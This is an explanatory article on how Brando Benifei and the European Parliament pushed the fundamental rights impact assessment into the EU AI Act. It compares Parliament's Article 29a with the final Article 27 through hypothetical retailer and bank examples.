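# Brando Benifei and the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU AI Act

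## Why Benifei wanted the users of AI to assess its effects on rights

In a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), an organisation sets out in writing how its use of an AI system may affect people's fundamental rights, before that use begins. These are the rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination and access to a court. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires a FRIA from some of the organisations that use AI in sensitive areas. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, did not include this duty in its April 2021 proposal. The European Parliament added it, and Brando Benifei, an Italian member in the Socialists and Democrats group (S&D), was one of those who pressed for it.

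Benifei was one of the AI Act's two co-rapporteurs, the members who lead Parliament's work on a draft law and its negotiations with the Commission and the member states' governments. He led for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian in the liberal Renew group, led for the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. When Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, Benifei also headed the delegation of Italy's Democratic Party there (Baccini, 2024, *Benifei*).

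The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, puts strict duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency for certain others and leaves most of the rest alone. A system may be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, or because its intended use falls in an area listed in Annex III, such as education, hiring, credit, public benefits or policing. The FRIA concerns the Annex III systems. Duties also depend on a company's or public body's role. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants is a provider, and an employer that uses it is a deployer. The early drafts called deployers "users".

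### The gap in the Commission's proposal

Nearly all the checks in the 2021 proposal fell on providers. They had to manage the risks of a high-risk system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the formal check that the system met the law's requirements. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight allied organisations pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, a paper from the spring of 2022, that providers ran this check themselves for most uses in Annex III. Users had much less to do. They had to follow the provider's instructions, ensure that any data they entered was relevant, monitor the system, keep its logs and stop using it if a serious incident occurred. They did not have to assess beforehand how the system might affect the people on whom they meant to use it.

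EDRi objected that much of the danger comes from why and where a system is used, which a provider cannot fully know. The paper gives the example of a facial authentication system that meets every technical requirement but may still amount to disproportionate surveillance in a particular shopping centre and discourage people from exercising their rights. The same difficulty arises with software that scores benefit claims for signs of fraud. Its maker can measure how often the scores are wrong on test data, but cannot know whether caseworkers in a given town will respond to a high score by reviewing the claim or by stopping payment.

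The Commission's proposal addressed context in part by requiring providers to choose data that suited the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which they intended the system to work, and to describe that setting in the instructions. But it is the user who knows the setting in which the system actually works, and the proposal contained almost nothing about users. EDRi also argued that if the law relies on providers to foresee and repair every problem, large technology firms end up setting the terms on which public services operate, whether or not they have the expertise or the interest to protect rights.

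The proposal did mention one assessment by users, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law already requires before any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The Commission told users to draw on the provider's information when they carried one out. During the negotiations, some argued that the DPIA made a separate FRIA superfluous, since it must consider risks to people's rights and freedoms in general. Alessandro Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, gives two reasons to doubt this. An organisation that uses a DPIA to examine discrimination, for example, tends to justify its decision in the categories of data protection, which hides its reasoning about discrimination. And in practice, organisations carrying out DPIAs give little attention to rights other than data protection.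 The two assessments are otherwise similar. Both are done before use, start from rights, need expert judgement and have to be repeated as circumstances change.

The other precedent for the FRIA is the human rights impact assessment, which companies have used for industrial projects such as a mine in Eritrea. Like a FRIA, it covers the full range of rights. But Mantelero points out that companies have mostly turned to it after problems arose, and that they were free to decide which of its recommendations to follow. More recently, the Dutch interior ministry had developed an impact assessment on human rights and algorithms for public authorities. EDRi quoted the Dutch minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, who had asked in Brussels in March 2022 whether risk checks by developers and privacy checks by deployers were enough. The proposal that reached Parliament in 2022 thus took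 a known method, made it compulsory, and required it before a user switched a system on.

### How the demand reached Parliament

Civil society organisations argued for these assessments in detail before Benifei did so in committee. EDRi wanted every user of high-risk AI to identify the people affected and publish an assessment covering the purpose, place and duration of use, its legality, its likely effects on rights, the particular risks to marginalised people, and steps to reduce harm. These organisations valued publication as much as the analysis, because affected people and public interest groups could use a published assessment to challenge a system.

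Benifei and Tudorache (2022), in *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, did not take up this demand. Their draft of 20 April 2022 amended Article 29, the article on users, without adding a duty to assess effects on rights. It did add other duties for users. Those who oversee a high-risk system would have to be competent, trained and properly resourced. Public authorities would have to register their use of such systems in an EU database. Users would also have to tell people when an Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them.

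The draft's last amendment, number 309, does mention a FRIA. It lists what public authorities must enter in the database, including a summary of the findings of the FRIA that they conduct under "the obligation of public authorities" set out in the regulation. But the article on users created no such obligation. The most likely explanation is that the co-rapporteurs had discussed a duty for public bodies but had not yet settled it, since their explanatory statement limits the draft to points on which they "could easily agree".

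The same coalition responded at once with a joint evaluation of the draft, published on 4 May 2022 (European Disability Forum [EDF], 2022). In Fair Trials' *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, the organisations welcomed the new duties on oversight and registration but objected that the draft "omits the crucial obligation" to conduct a FRIA before deployment. Without it, they wrote, the Act would offer no meaningful way to hold users to account.

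A week later, on 11 May, the two committees debated the draft. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*, Benifei announced a request for an impact study that would take better account of vulnerable people and groups. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party, urged colleagues to weigh the pros and cons to avoid hindering AI's development.

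By 30 June MEPs had tabled some 3,000 amendments, and much of that day's debate was about protecting fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reports that the S&D group wanted a fundamental rights impact assessment before high-risk systems were used, and that several other groups agreed. "This is a crucial point that is missing in the Commission's proposal", Benifei said.

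The order of events suggests that campaigners supplied the detailed demand and that Benifei and the S&D group brought it into the negotiation. It does not prove that the criticism in May changed Benifei's mind. Amendment 309 shows that both co-rapporteurs were already considering the assessment, at least for public authorities, before the coalition complained. In April the assessment was an isolated item in an annex, but by June Benifei was treating its absence as a main defect of the Commission's text.

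### Benifei's reasons

Benifei's remarks in committee were brief, but the reasons behind them appear in two articles he wrote after the Act became law. *Supporting the development and use of trustworthy AI*, written for policy readers in Brussels, is on page 12 of issue 78 of The European Files, *Promoting excellence in the field of AI will strengthen Europe's potential* (January 2025). *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025), in the Italian *BioLaw Journal*, gives a longer account of the negotiations. It is a signed article, so the first person in it is Benifei's. Both articles defend a finished compromise and should be read with that in mind.

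Benifei argues that the Act had to address harm that had already happened, not only hypothetical risks. He recalls that during the months of negotiation, citizens described how opaque algorithms in welfare systems had wrongly flagged them as fraudsters, and workers described automated selection procedures that had shut them out. In the European Files article he again mentions applicants for state support, and adds students whom a badly configured algorithm had misjudged, with direct consequences for their academic future. He names no country or system, so a reader cannot check from these texts whether a prior assessment would have caught the faults. But in each example, an institution used a system on people who depended on its decision, and the Commission's proposal required least at that stage.

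Benifei writes that the assessment is meant to force the deployer "to pause and reflect" on the negative effects that AI might have on people. An organisation that has to write down whom a system will affect, and how, before switching it on has a chance to notice a problem while it can still easily change course. This is less than EDRi had wanted, because an organisation can reflect in private, whereas the campaigners wanted a published document that outsiders could use. In a later, more ambitious account, Benifei groups the prior assessment with stronger means of redress and clear duties for national supervisory authorities, and calls them structural guarantees as opposed to symbolic declarations. The passage concerns Parliament's resistance to biometric surveillance and predictive policing, which suggests that Benifei saw the FRIA partly as a safeguard on police use of AI.

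Benifei believed that public bodies owe more care than private firms, for two reasons. A person who dislikes how a company uses AI may find a cheaper or better alternative, while someone who needs a benefit or a permit has only one authority to turn to. The state and the police also exercise power over people that has legal effects, and they can take away people's freedom. The Commission had accepted similar premises in 2021. It described applicants for public assistance as typically dependent on the authorities and cited a "significant degree of power imbalance" in law enforcement. It concluded that AI systems used in these areas should count as high-risk, which mainly meant more obligations for their providers. Benifei thought the authorities using the systems should bear responsibility too.

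This reasoning fits public bodies better than companies. For private users, Benifei says only that the negotiators obtained the duty in sectors "with a high social impact such as banking". A bank's customer can in principle go elsewhere, though less easily if every bank relies on similar scores. A better reason for including banks is in the Commission's own text, which noted that credit scores determine people's access to housing, electricity and telecommunications. The argument that people cannot go elsewhere also fits poorly with the S&D group's position of June 2022, which called for an assessment before the use of high-risk systems without limiting it to the public sector. The 2025 article therefore explains the compromise better than the original demand.

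Benifei's last reason is economic. People buy household appliances with confidence because a CE mark shows that the product meets EU safety rules, and Benifei thinks AI will not spread widely without similar trust. In an interview with the consultancy Publyon in spring 2024, Benifei described the whole regulation's aim as "building more trust for more uptake of AI". On this view, an assessment that slows one deployment helps adoption overall, because each publicised failure makes people warier of the next system.

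Benifei supports this empirical claim with analogies (food standards, the EU's data protection law) but no figures. In the same issue of The European Files, Dara Calleary, an Irish minister, agreed that public trust is a prerequisite for widespread adoption, while Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, warned that overregulation puts European companies at a disadvantage and drives innovation abroad. The magazine's editorial reported that fewer than 10% of small and medium-sized European firms used AI, and stressed investment, infrastructure and skills as remedies. Trust may well be necessary for adoption, but nothing in these texts shows that a lack of trust was what held European firms back, or that an assessment the public might never see would create it.

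### Fundamental rights in a product safety law

These reasons rest on Benifei's broader view that the AI Act reaffirms a European model founded on the primacy of fundamental rights. As evidence, Benifei cites Article 1, saying that Parliament's amendments explicitly added respect for human rights. An early form of this change appears in the April 2022 draft, where Amendment 48 added to Article 1 a reference to rules on high-risk AI that ensure a high level of protection of "health, safety, fundamental rights and the Union values". "Fundamental rights" is the EU's usual name for the human rights that its own law protects.

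The first recital of the Commission's proposal already listed the protection of fundamental rights among the reasons for the law. But recitals form the preamble to an EU regulation and impose no duties of their own, whereas Article 1 is part of the binding text and guides how the rest is read. Benifei and Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs, together made the change to Article 1 and a matching one to Article 9, so that a provider's risk management would have to cover risks to fundamental rights by name.

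Mantelero doubts that such wording changes the character of the law. The AI Act is essentially product safety regulation, which is why, Mantelero argues, it pays limited attention to fundamental rights. Product safety law rests on the assumption that useful products carry hazards. Makers must reduce a hazard to an acceptable level and may then sell the product. Under the AI Act, a risk may therefore remain high after mitigation if the expected benefits of AI justify it. Mantelero compares this approach to the early industrial revolution, when legal systems tolerated some side effects for individuals and society in return for the benefits of investment. EU data protection law is stricter here because it treats a high risk to people's rights as a limit that an organisation may cross only if a weighing of interests justifies the intrusion.

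Benifei's own words partly support the objection. The CE mark is the symbol of product safety law, and Benifei praises the Act for seeking "the right balance between innovation and respect for human rights", which implies that rights do not have primacy. In their explanatory statement, Benifei and Tudorache had also accepted the Commission's risk-based approach and named the uptake of AI as a goal alongside the protection of rights. Benifei wanted to add protections to this structure and never proposed to replace it.

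On the FRIA, though, Mantelero's conclusion is much closer to Benifei's. Mantelero credits Parliament with winning the assessment from a Commission that had stressed fundamental rights without building them adequately into its risk model, and regards it as an exception to the Act's general logic. Article 27, the final version of the duty, does not mention acceptable risk, and the Act does not make cost-effectiveness a criterion for the assessment. Mantelero argues that because the Act provides no general exception from fundamental rights, a deployer may not accept a high risk to them merely because the system is useful. Competing interests can still justify restricting rights, but only if the restriction passes the ordinary legal test of being necessary and proportionate.

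This is a scholar's inference, based partly on what the Act leaves out, and it would require more of deployers than Benifei's phrase about pausing and reflecting. If a welfare office found that its fraud software wrongly flagged one group of claimants far more often than others, it would have reflected, in Benifei's sense, once it had recorded the problem and thought about it. On Mantelero's reading, the office could not then justify going ahead by citing the money the software saves. It would have to reduce the risk or show that restricting those claimants' rights was necessary and proportionate.

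## Parliament's version of the assessment, step by step

Six months after Benifei told colleagues that the Commission's proposal was missing a crucial point, he and Tudorache were negotiating how to word it. Agence Europe's *High risk AI systems* reports that the co-rapporteurs discussed compromise amendments on 11 January 2023, and that one issue was whether to include a FRIA for high-risk systems. The assessment would cover matters such as the geographical scope of the use, risks to particular groups, environmental effects and compliance with existing European and national rules, all of which were still in the text in June.

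*A preview into the European Parliament's position* (2023), a post by the law firm Covington on Inside Privacy, quotes a draft of 16 January that required users to assess a high-risk system in "the specific context of use" before using it. The draft also required employers to get their workers' consent to such systems. By June, employers only had to inform the workers and consult their representatives with a view to reaching an agreement.

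Bertuzzi (2023) reported in *AI Act* that the co-rapporteurs' draft of 24 February kept the assessment, slightly shortened the list of minimum elements and exempted systems that manage critical infrastructure.

A change elsewhere in the text mattered more because it affected which systems needed an assessment. In the Commission's proposal, every system listed in Annex III was high-risk. By mid-February, Parliament's draft counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* credits the S&D group with the reference to fundamental rights. Without it, software that screens job applicants might not have counted as high-risk, since it rarely endangers anyone's health or safety.

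The two committees adopted the report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. Only The Left group did not support it, though two groups on the right, Identity and Democracy and the European Conservatives and Reformists, were divided. The full Parliament approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Law Society of Ireland, *EU ban for AI social-scoring and biometric profiling*, 2023).

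These votes covered the whole negotiating position, so they do not measure support for the assessment alone. The centre-right EPP opposed the ban on biometric identification, which went to a separate vote in committee. Agence Europe mentions no similar fight over the FRIA. After the plenary vote, Benifei promised to "fight to protect our position" in the talks with the Council, in a statement published in Cyber Magazine's *MEPs ready to negotiate rules for safe and transparent AI*.

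### Which deployers had to do it

The duty is in Amendment 413, which added a new Article 29a but never became law in this form. The European Parliament (2024) published the full set of amendments in the EU's Official Journal, including a recital that justifies the duty with an argument about context much like EDRi's.

Article 29a required any deployer of a high-risk Annex III system, whether a private company or a public body, to carry out the assessment. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as traffic management or the supply of water and electricity, were exempt.

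Suppose a retailer with 8,000 employees buys software that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and rejects the lower half before a recruiter sees them. Annex III lists systems for screening or filtering job applications, so the retailer has to do an assessment if the software also poses a significant risk, which is hard to deny in this case.

The supplier of a milder product could send the national supervisory authority a reasoned notification that its system posed no significant risk, and the authority had three months to object. In *Big win for fundamental rights* (2023), ECNL, a civil society organisation that had campaigned for the assessment, called this a loophole that might let companies escape the Act's requirements entirely. The amendments left open whether a deployer could rely on its supplier's notification if the authority did not reply.

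### The nine elements

The retailer's assessment had to contain at least nine elements. The table shows what the retailer might write under each. The official list skips the letter (i).

| Required element | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| (a) Purpose | Choose which applications a recruiter reads |
| (b) Place and period | Shop and office jobs in Italy and Spain, for two years |
| (c) People affected | Everyone who applies, about 60,000 people a year |
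| (d) Compliance with fundamental rights law | Lawyers check the use against equality and data protection law |
| (e) Foreseeable impact on rights | Qualified people may lose a chance of work because of an error or a biased score |
| (f) Risks to marginalised or vulnerable people | Low scores for career gaps may harm parents and people who have been ill |
| (g) Harm to the environment | Electricity used to run the software |
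| (h) Detailed plan to reduce the harm | Stop scoring career gaps, compare rejection rates by sex and age each month, and have recruiters reread a sample of rejected CVs |
| (j) Governance | A named manager can overrule the software, and rejected applicants can complain and ask for a new decision |

Elements (d) and (h) are the most demanding. Element (d) required the retailer to verify that its use was lawful, not just describe it, and (h) required it to say what it would do about the harms it had found.

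### What followed from the assessment

During the assessment, the retailer had to notify the supervisory authority and "relevant stakeholders". It also had to involve, as far as possible, representatives of the people likely to be affected. The article lists equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, data protection agencies and the social partners (trade unions and employers' organisations). These bodies had six weeks to respond. Job applicants have no organisation of their own, so the retailer would probably hear from a union and an equality body. The retailer did not have to publish their comments or explain why it had rejected them.

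Small and medium-sized firms could skip the notification and the consultation, but they still had to write the assessment. The recital's loose wording could suggest a wider exemption, but the article limits it to notification and consultation. Public authorities could also be excused from consulting in certain exceptional cases, for example to protect people's life and health.

Under the strictest rule, if the retailer could not find a detailed plan to mitigate the risks, it had to refrain from using the software and promptly inform the provider and the authority. But Article 29a set no standard for how well the plan had to work. Providers had to reduce a system's remaining risk until it could reasonably be judged acceptable, but the article set no comparable test for deployers. Suppose the software rejects parents returning to work at twice the rate of other applicants, and the retailer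 plans to review the figures every three months. That plan could be detailed and still leave most of the disparity in place. Equality law might forbid using the software, but it is unclear whether Article 29a would.

The article also did not say who would check the plan. The authority learned that an assessment was under way, but the retailer did not have to send it the finished document or wait for approval. A deployer had to report the outcome only if it could not find a plan and had given up the system. A deployer with a weak plan could go ahead without reporting anything further.

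Outside checks would therefore have come mostly after the software was in use. The retailer would have had to tell applicants about the system and about their right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affected them. Anyone who thought a system relating to them infringed the Act could have complained to the authority. Failing to do the assessment could probably have led to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, although the clause refers to non-compliance "of the AI system" and does not mention deployers.

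The amendments gave little guidance on how to do an assessment well. They required the Commission to write guidelines on a list of subjects that did not include Article 29a, although the list was not exhaustive. ECNL was glad that technical standards bodies would not be able to dictate how to do the assessment. Their exclusion kept judgements about rights away from engineers, but it also left the retailer without an agreed method for completing the assessment's nine headings.

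Public authorities had to publish a summary of the assessment's results when they registered their use of a system in the EU database. So did "gatekeepers", the very large platforms designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Registration was voluntary for other private companies, although ECNL wrote that all deployers of high-risk systems had to register. The retailer could therefore keep its assessment private, but the recital encouraged it to put a summary on its website.

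The rules on the DPIA were stricter and inconsistent. One article required deployers to publish a summary of it, while Article 29a required them to publish the DPIA itself "as an addendum". Read literally, the rules required the retailer to publish its DPIA as an attachment to a rights assessment that it could keep private.

The duty applied to the first use of a system. In similar cases the retailer could reuse an earlier assessment or draw on one by the supplier. It had to do a new one if it considered that the listed criteria were "not longer met" [sic]. This wording is awkward because most of the nine elements are topics to write about, which cannot be "met". It probably meant that a real change, such as using the software for promotions or in another country, required a new assessment. The retailer itself decided when one was needed, and there was no fixed date for a review.

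### Did it duplicate other checks?

Opponents of the duty argued that existing law and other parts of the Act already did the same job. Lawrence-Archer (2023), in *Ensuring consideration of fundamental rights in the EU AI Act*, a legal opinion written for the data rights agency AWO in August 2023, divides the objection into three claims:

- The DPIA already covers risks to people's rights.
- Article 9 already makes providers manage the risks of their systems.
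- Articles 61 to 63 already provide for monitoring and for reports of serious incidents.

The opinion, which the campaign group Avaaz hosts on its website, reports these claims second-hand and does not name anyone who made them. It may not present the objection in its strongest form.

The reply to the second and third claims is convincing. EDRi points out that providers cannot fully know how a system will be used, and Lawrence-Archer adds the example of software that predicts how good someone is at solving problems. It could set the starting level in an online game, with little effect on anyone's rights, or sort applicants for government jobs, with a large effect. Monitoring and incident reports come too late to prevent the first harm, though they could improve later assessments.

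The DPIA is the harder case, and Lawrence-Archer accepts that it overlaps considerably with the fundamental rights impact assessment. Both describe the purpose, examine the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. He argues that gaps remain, first because a DPIA is required only where an organisation processes personal data. He gives four examples of systems that could harm people without processing personal data: a navigation app that sends traffic through quiet streets, software that allocates police patrols, a system that sets train fares, and one that predicts where migrants' boats will need help.

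The gap exists but is smaller than the four examples suggest, because only the last clearly fits Parliament's Annex III, which included forecasts of migration movements. The navigation app and the fare system do not appear to be on the list, and the patrol software is close to the predictive policing that Parliament wanted to ban.

He also argues that a system, such as software that schedules job interviews, can be high-risk under the AI Act without reaching the threshold for a DPIA. This is true under the Commission's text, where any system intended for recruitment was high-risk. Under Parliament's text, scheduling software would probably not pose a significant risk, in which case it would need neither assessment.

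Lawrence-Archer next points out that official guidance on DPIAs in France, the Netherlands and Ireland concentrates on privacy and data security, and that the Irish examples leave out discrimination by algorithms. He admits he cannot prove that organisations neglect other rights, because they rarely publish their DPIAs and disputes over the content are rare. Mantelero came to the same view, but the opinion draws on his earlier work, so the two are not fully independent.

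The reply is strongest on the deployer's duties. Data protection law requires consulting the people affected only "where appropriate", and leaves it to the authority to step in if a serious risk remains. Article 29a made consultation the rule for larger deployers and barred them from starting without a plan.

The retailer would very likely need a DPIA anyway, because CVs are personal data and its software rejects applicants by itself. A careful DPIA would also examine discrimination. Beyond this, Article 29a added the six-week consultation, the arrangements for complaints and the duty not to use the software if there was no plan to reduce the risks.

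That is enough to answer the charge of redundancy. It does not show that deployers needed a second document, since the same duties could have been added to the DPIA wherever personal data was involved. Parliament moved towards this by requiring deployers to carry out the two assessments together. But Lawrence-Archer goes too far in calling the new duty "readily enforceable". An authority could easily have punished a retailer that had written no assessment, but would have found it much harder to punish one with a detailed, useless plan.

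## What the final law requires, and of whom

Negotiations with the Council began on 14 June 2023, straight after Parliament's vote. The member states had adopted a version of the Act without a FRIA in December 2022. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States*, they relied instead on existing EU data protection law.

### Who cut what, and why

Spain took over the Council's presidency on 1 July and negotiated for the governments. Its note of 10 July, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), asked them to accept a FRIA "for the sake of reaching a comprehensive compromise", on these conditions:

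- Only public-sector users would do the assessment.
- They would cover only what no other legal duty, such as the DPIA, already covered.
- They would check that the provider had met its own duties, then look only at the risks that remained.
- The six-week consultation would become voluntary or disappear.

The presidency wanted to avoid overlap and extra burden, but in July it gave no specific reason for leaving out private companies. By November, according to Wolters Kluwer's blog post *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* (2023), the Council had put forward three options: limit Parliament's assessment to matters that the rest of the Act did not cover, have deployers send the authority a completed template, or merge the duty into the other rules on high-risk systems. All three applied only to public authorities, on the ground that companies would have similar obligations under the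 coming Due Diligence Directive, a law on the harm that large companies do to human rights and the environment.

Supporters of Parliament's version spent the autumn trying to stop these cuts. On 12 September, Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani (2023) published an open letter in *Norma UE su AI, “appello urgente per una solida valutazione d’impatto”*, with about 100 signatories, mostly academics. More than 150 professors had backed the appeal by 27 September, according to ANSA (2023). The signatories asked for clear criteria, public summaries, participation by the people affected and a role for public authorities. They also proposed that the provider assess a product across all its possible uses and that the deployer add the effects of its own use. Mantelero, who reads the final article more favourably than most, therefore campaigned for the duty as well as studying it.

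More than sixty civil society organisations, including Amnesty International, Access Now and EDRi, wrote to the negotiators on 28 September, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments of AI*. Bertuzzi reported that the presidency circulated a discussion paper on fundamental rights on 13 October. Ten days later, on the eve of the fourth trilogue, campaigners urged Benifei and Tudorache in an open letter, Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023), to resist pressure to weaken Parliament's text.

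Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, made the most practical argument for keeping the requirement for private firms. Equinet's *Ensuring strong equality and fundamental rights safeguards in the political agreement* pointed out that the networks' members enforce the right to non-discrimination against organisations that use AI, and that evidence of an AI system's effects is especially hard to get. An assessment would supply some of that evidence. They also thought the Due Diligence Directive required less of companies, which would leave people with weaker protection against private users of AI than public ones. They were right, because the directive adopted in 2024 covered only companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, which left out most employers.

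Parliament compromised on the FRIA. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*, Benifei had told a congress of privacy professionals on 15 November that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, but that it wanted an agreement and felt the urgency.

The presidency now considered some form of FRIA "absolutely necessary" for Parliament to accept the whole Act, according to its next note, dated 24 November and also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023). It was also willing to include private companies that provided services of general interest. In return, it wanted a "light version" that replaced the consultation with a notification to the authority. The presidency described the FRIA as closely linked to the disputes over banned practices and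 exceptions for the police, which suggests that it saw the assessment partly as something to offer Parliament in exchange for concessions on those issues.

Some cuts have no explanation in either note. By 24 November, the working draft no longer included Parliament's bar on using a system without a mitigation plan, or the environmental element. The draft still had the duty to verify compliance with fundamental rights law, but in square brackets, and the presidency's own version left it out. The notes present the presidency's view and do not identify which governments wanted each cut.

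The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate*. The last trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a deal on the 8th. The duty expanded again in those final two weeks. The presidency's November version covered only risks to vulnerable people and did not mention credit or insurance. The final article covers risks to every affected group, requires arrangements for complaints, and applies to some uses by banks and insurers. European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the press release on the deal, lists a FRIA "applicable also to the insurance and banking sectors" among the MEPs' successes but does not identify who proposed adding those sectors.

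### Article 27 as adopted

The Commission publishes the adopted text on its AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page. The duty applies to three groups of deployers:

- bodies governed by public law, such as ministries and municipalities
- private entities that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare or social housing
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

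Public bodies and private providers of public services have this duty for every high-risk use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. Read literally, the law requires a private hospital that provides a public service to assess software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, although hiring is not itself a public service. For banks and insurers, the duty depends on what the system is used for.

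The assessment has six elements:

- (a) the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- (b) how long and how often it will use the system
- (c) the categories of people and groups likely to be affected
- (d) the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information
- (e) how it will carry out human oversight
- (f) what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaint mechanisms

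Parliament's nine elements were a minimum, whereas Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, treats these six as exhaustive. The range of rights is still wide, and according to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis' *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment under EU AI Act* (2024), it includes everything in the EU Charter, including workers' rights and consumer protection, and possibly rights outside it.

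The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, then notify the market surveillance authority of the results by submitting a completed template. The AI Office, part of the Commission, must develop this template as a questionnaire, with an automated tool. An authority can exempt a deployer from notification if the authority has urgently allowed the system onto the market, for instance for public security. In cases similar to one already assessed, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's assessment. The deployer must update the information if it considers that any of the six elements has changed.

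Under the original paragraph 4, the FRIA would "complement" a DPIA that already met part of the duty. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act and postponed its high-risk duties, made this more specific. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* page, a deployer may refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and the template must leave room for this. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi and eight other organisations accept that this can avoid duplication, but fear that deployers will cite a DPIA for everything and never do the rest of the assessment. The wording gives some protection because it permits a cross-reference only where the DPIA already meets the obligation, though somebody would have to check that it does.

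The table sets Parliament's version beside the law.

| | Article 29a (Parliament, June 2023) | Article 27 (final law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | All deployers of Annex III systems except critical infrastructure | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance |
| Content | At least nine elements, including a legal check, environmental harm and a detailed mitigation plan | Six elements, with measures to take if risks materialise |
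| Consultation | Six weeks for equality bodies, unions and others; optional for small firms | None required |
| No mitigation plan | The deployer must not use the system | No equivalent rule |
| Publication | Public authorities and gatekeepers publish a summary | Public authorities publish a summary in the EU database, except for police, migration, asylum and border uses |
| Supervision | The deployer notifies the authority during the assessment but need not send the finished document | The deployer sends the authority the results in a completed template |

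The final law is stricter on supervision, since every deployer that is not exempt must now send its results to the authority. The authority still does not approve them, and the deployer does not have to wait for a reply.

The final law suggests consultation only in its preamble. Under recital 96, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, particularly in the public sector. Equality bodies therefore lost their guaranteed six weeks to comment. Article 77, as adopted, does let them request documents that deployers keep under the Act when they need the documents for their work, though EDRi counts this among the safeguards that the AI Omnibus weakened or complicated.

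### Registration and fines

Public authorities, and those acting on their behalf, must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database and include summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) criticises the law for not requiring this of private deployers.

It is even more critical of the rules for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Authorities in these areas register limited information in a section that the public cannot see. Under Article 49, the deployer's entry states who the deployer is, who submitted the entry and where to find the provider's entry, but it does not include a summary of the FRIA. A police force must still do the assessment and, as a rule, notify the market surveillance authority. But people affected by its software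 cannot read even a summary in the database, although police power was one of Benifei's main reasons for asking more of public bodies.

The police face a condition that other deployers do not. Under Article 5, they may use real-time facial recognition and similar systems in public places only if they have completed a FRIA, though the assessment still need not meet any stated standard of quality.

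The Act's fines do not clearly cover Article 27. Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching listed provisions, which include Article 26, on deployers' general duties, but not Article 27. Member states must also set penalties for infringements of the Act generally, so a deployer that skips its FRIA may still face a national penalty, which would vary by country.

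### A bank scores its loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys software that scores applicants for personal loans. It will automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, and send the rest to a loan officer. Annex III lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness, so the bank must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) even though it is a private company. The provider cannot avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the software poses no significant risk, because the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

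The bank first describes this process and states that it will use the software continuously for three years, scoring each application once. It then identifies the people affected. The provider warns in its instructions that the scores are less reliable for people with short credit histories. The bank knows that many of its applicants are students and recent immigrants, so it records the risk that the software will wrongly refuse them, which could also stop them from renting a home or starting a course. This step depends on knowledge that the provider did not have, as campaigners had argued since 2022.

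For human oversight, the bank explains which scores its loan officers review and when they may overrule the software. Finally, it sets out what it will do if applicants are wrongly refused. It might suspend automatic rejections for short credit histories, name a manager to decide the matter and tell applicants how to complain. Much of this will already be in the bank's DPIA, which it can now cite or copy. The bank sends the completed template to its market surveillance authority, normally the national financial supervisor, and may then start using the software.

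The bank does not have to consult students or immigrants, publish anything or register its use of the software. Suppose its tests show that the software refuses recent immigrants twice as often as other applicants who repay equally well. Article 29a would have barred the bank from using the software without a mitigation plan. Article 27 requires the bank to record the risk and its planned response but does not itself forbid the bank to use the software, although equality or data protection law might.

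If the same bank also buys software to rank job applicants, it needs no FRIA for that software. Article 27 covers private deployers only when they provide public services, score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers therefore fall outside it, even though hiring software can also be high-risk under the Act.

### How Benifei and his group described the result

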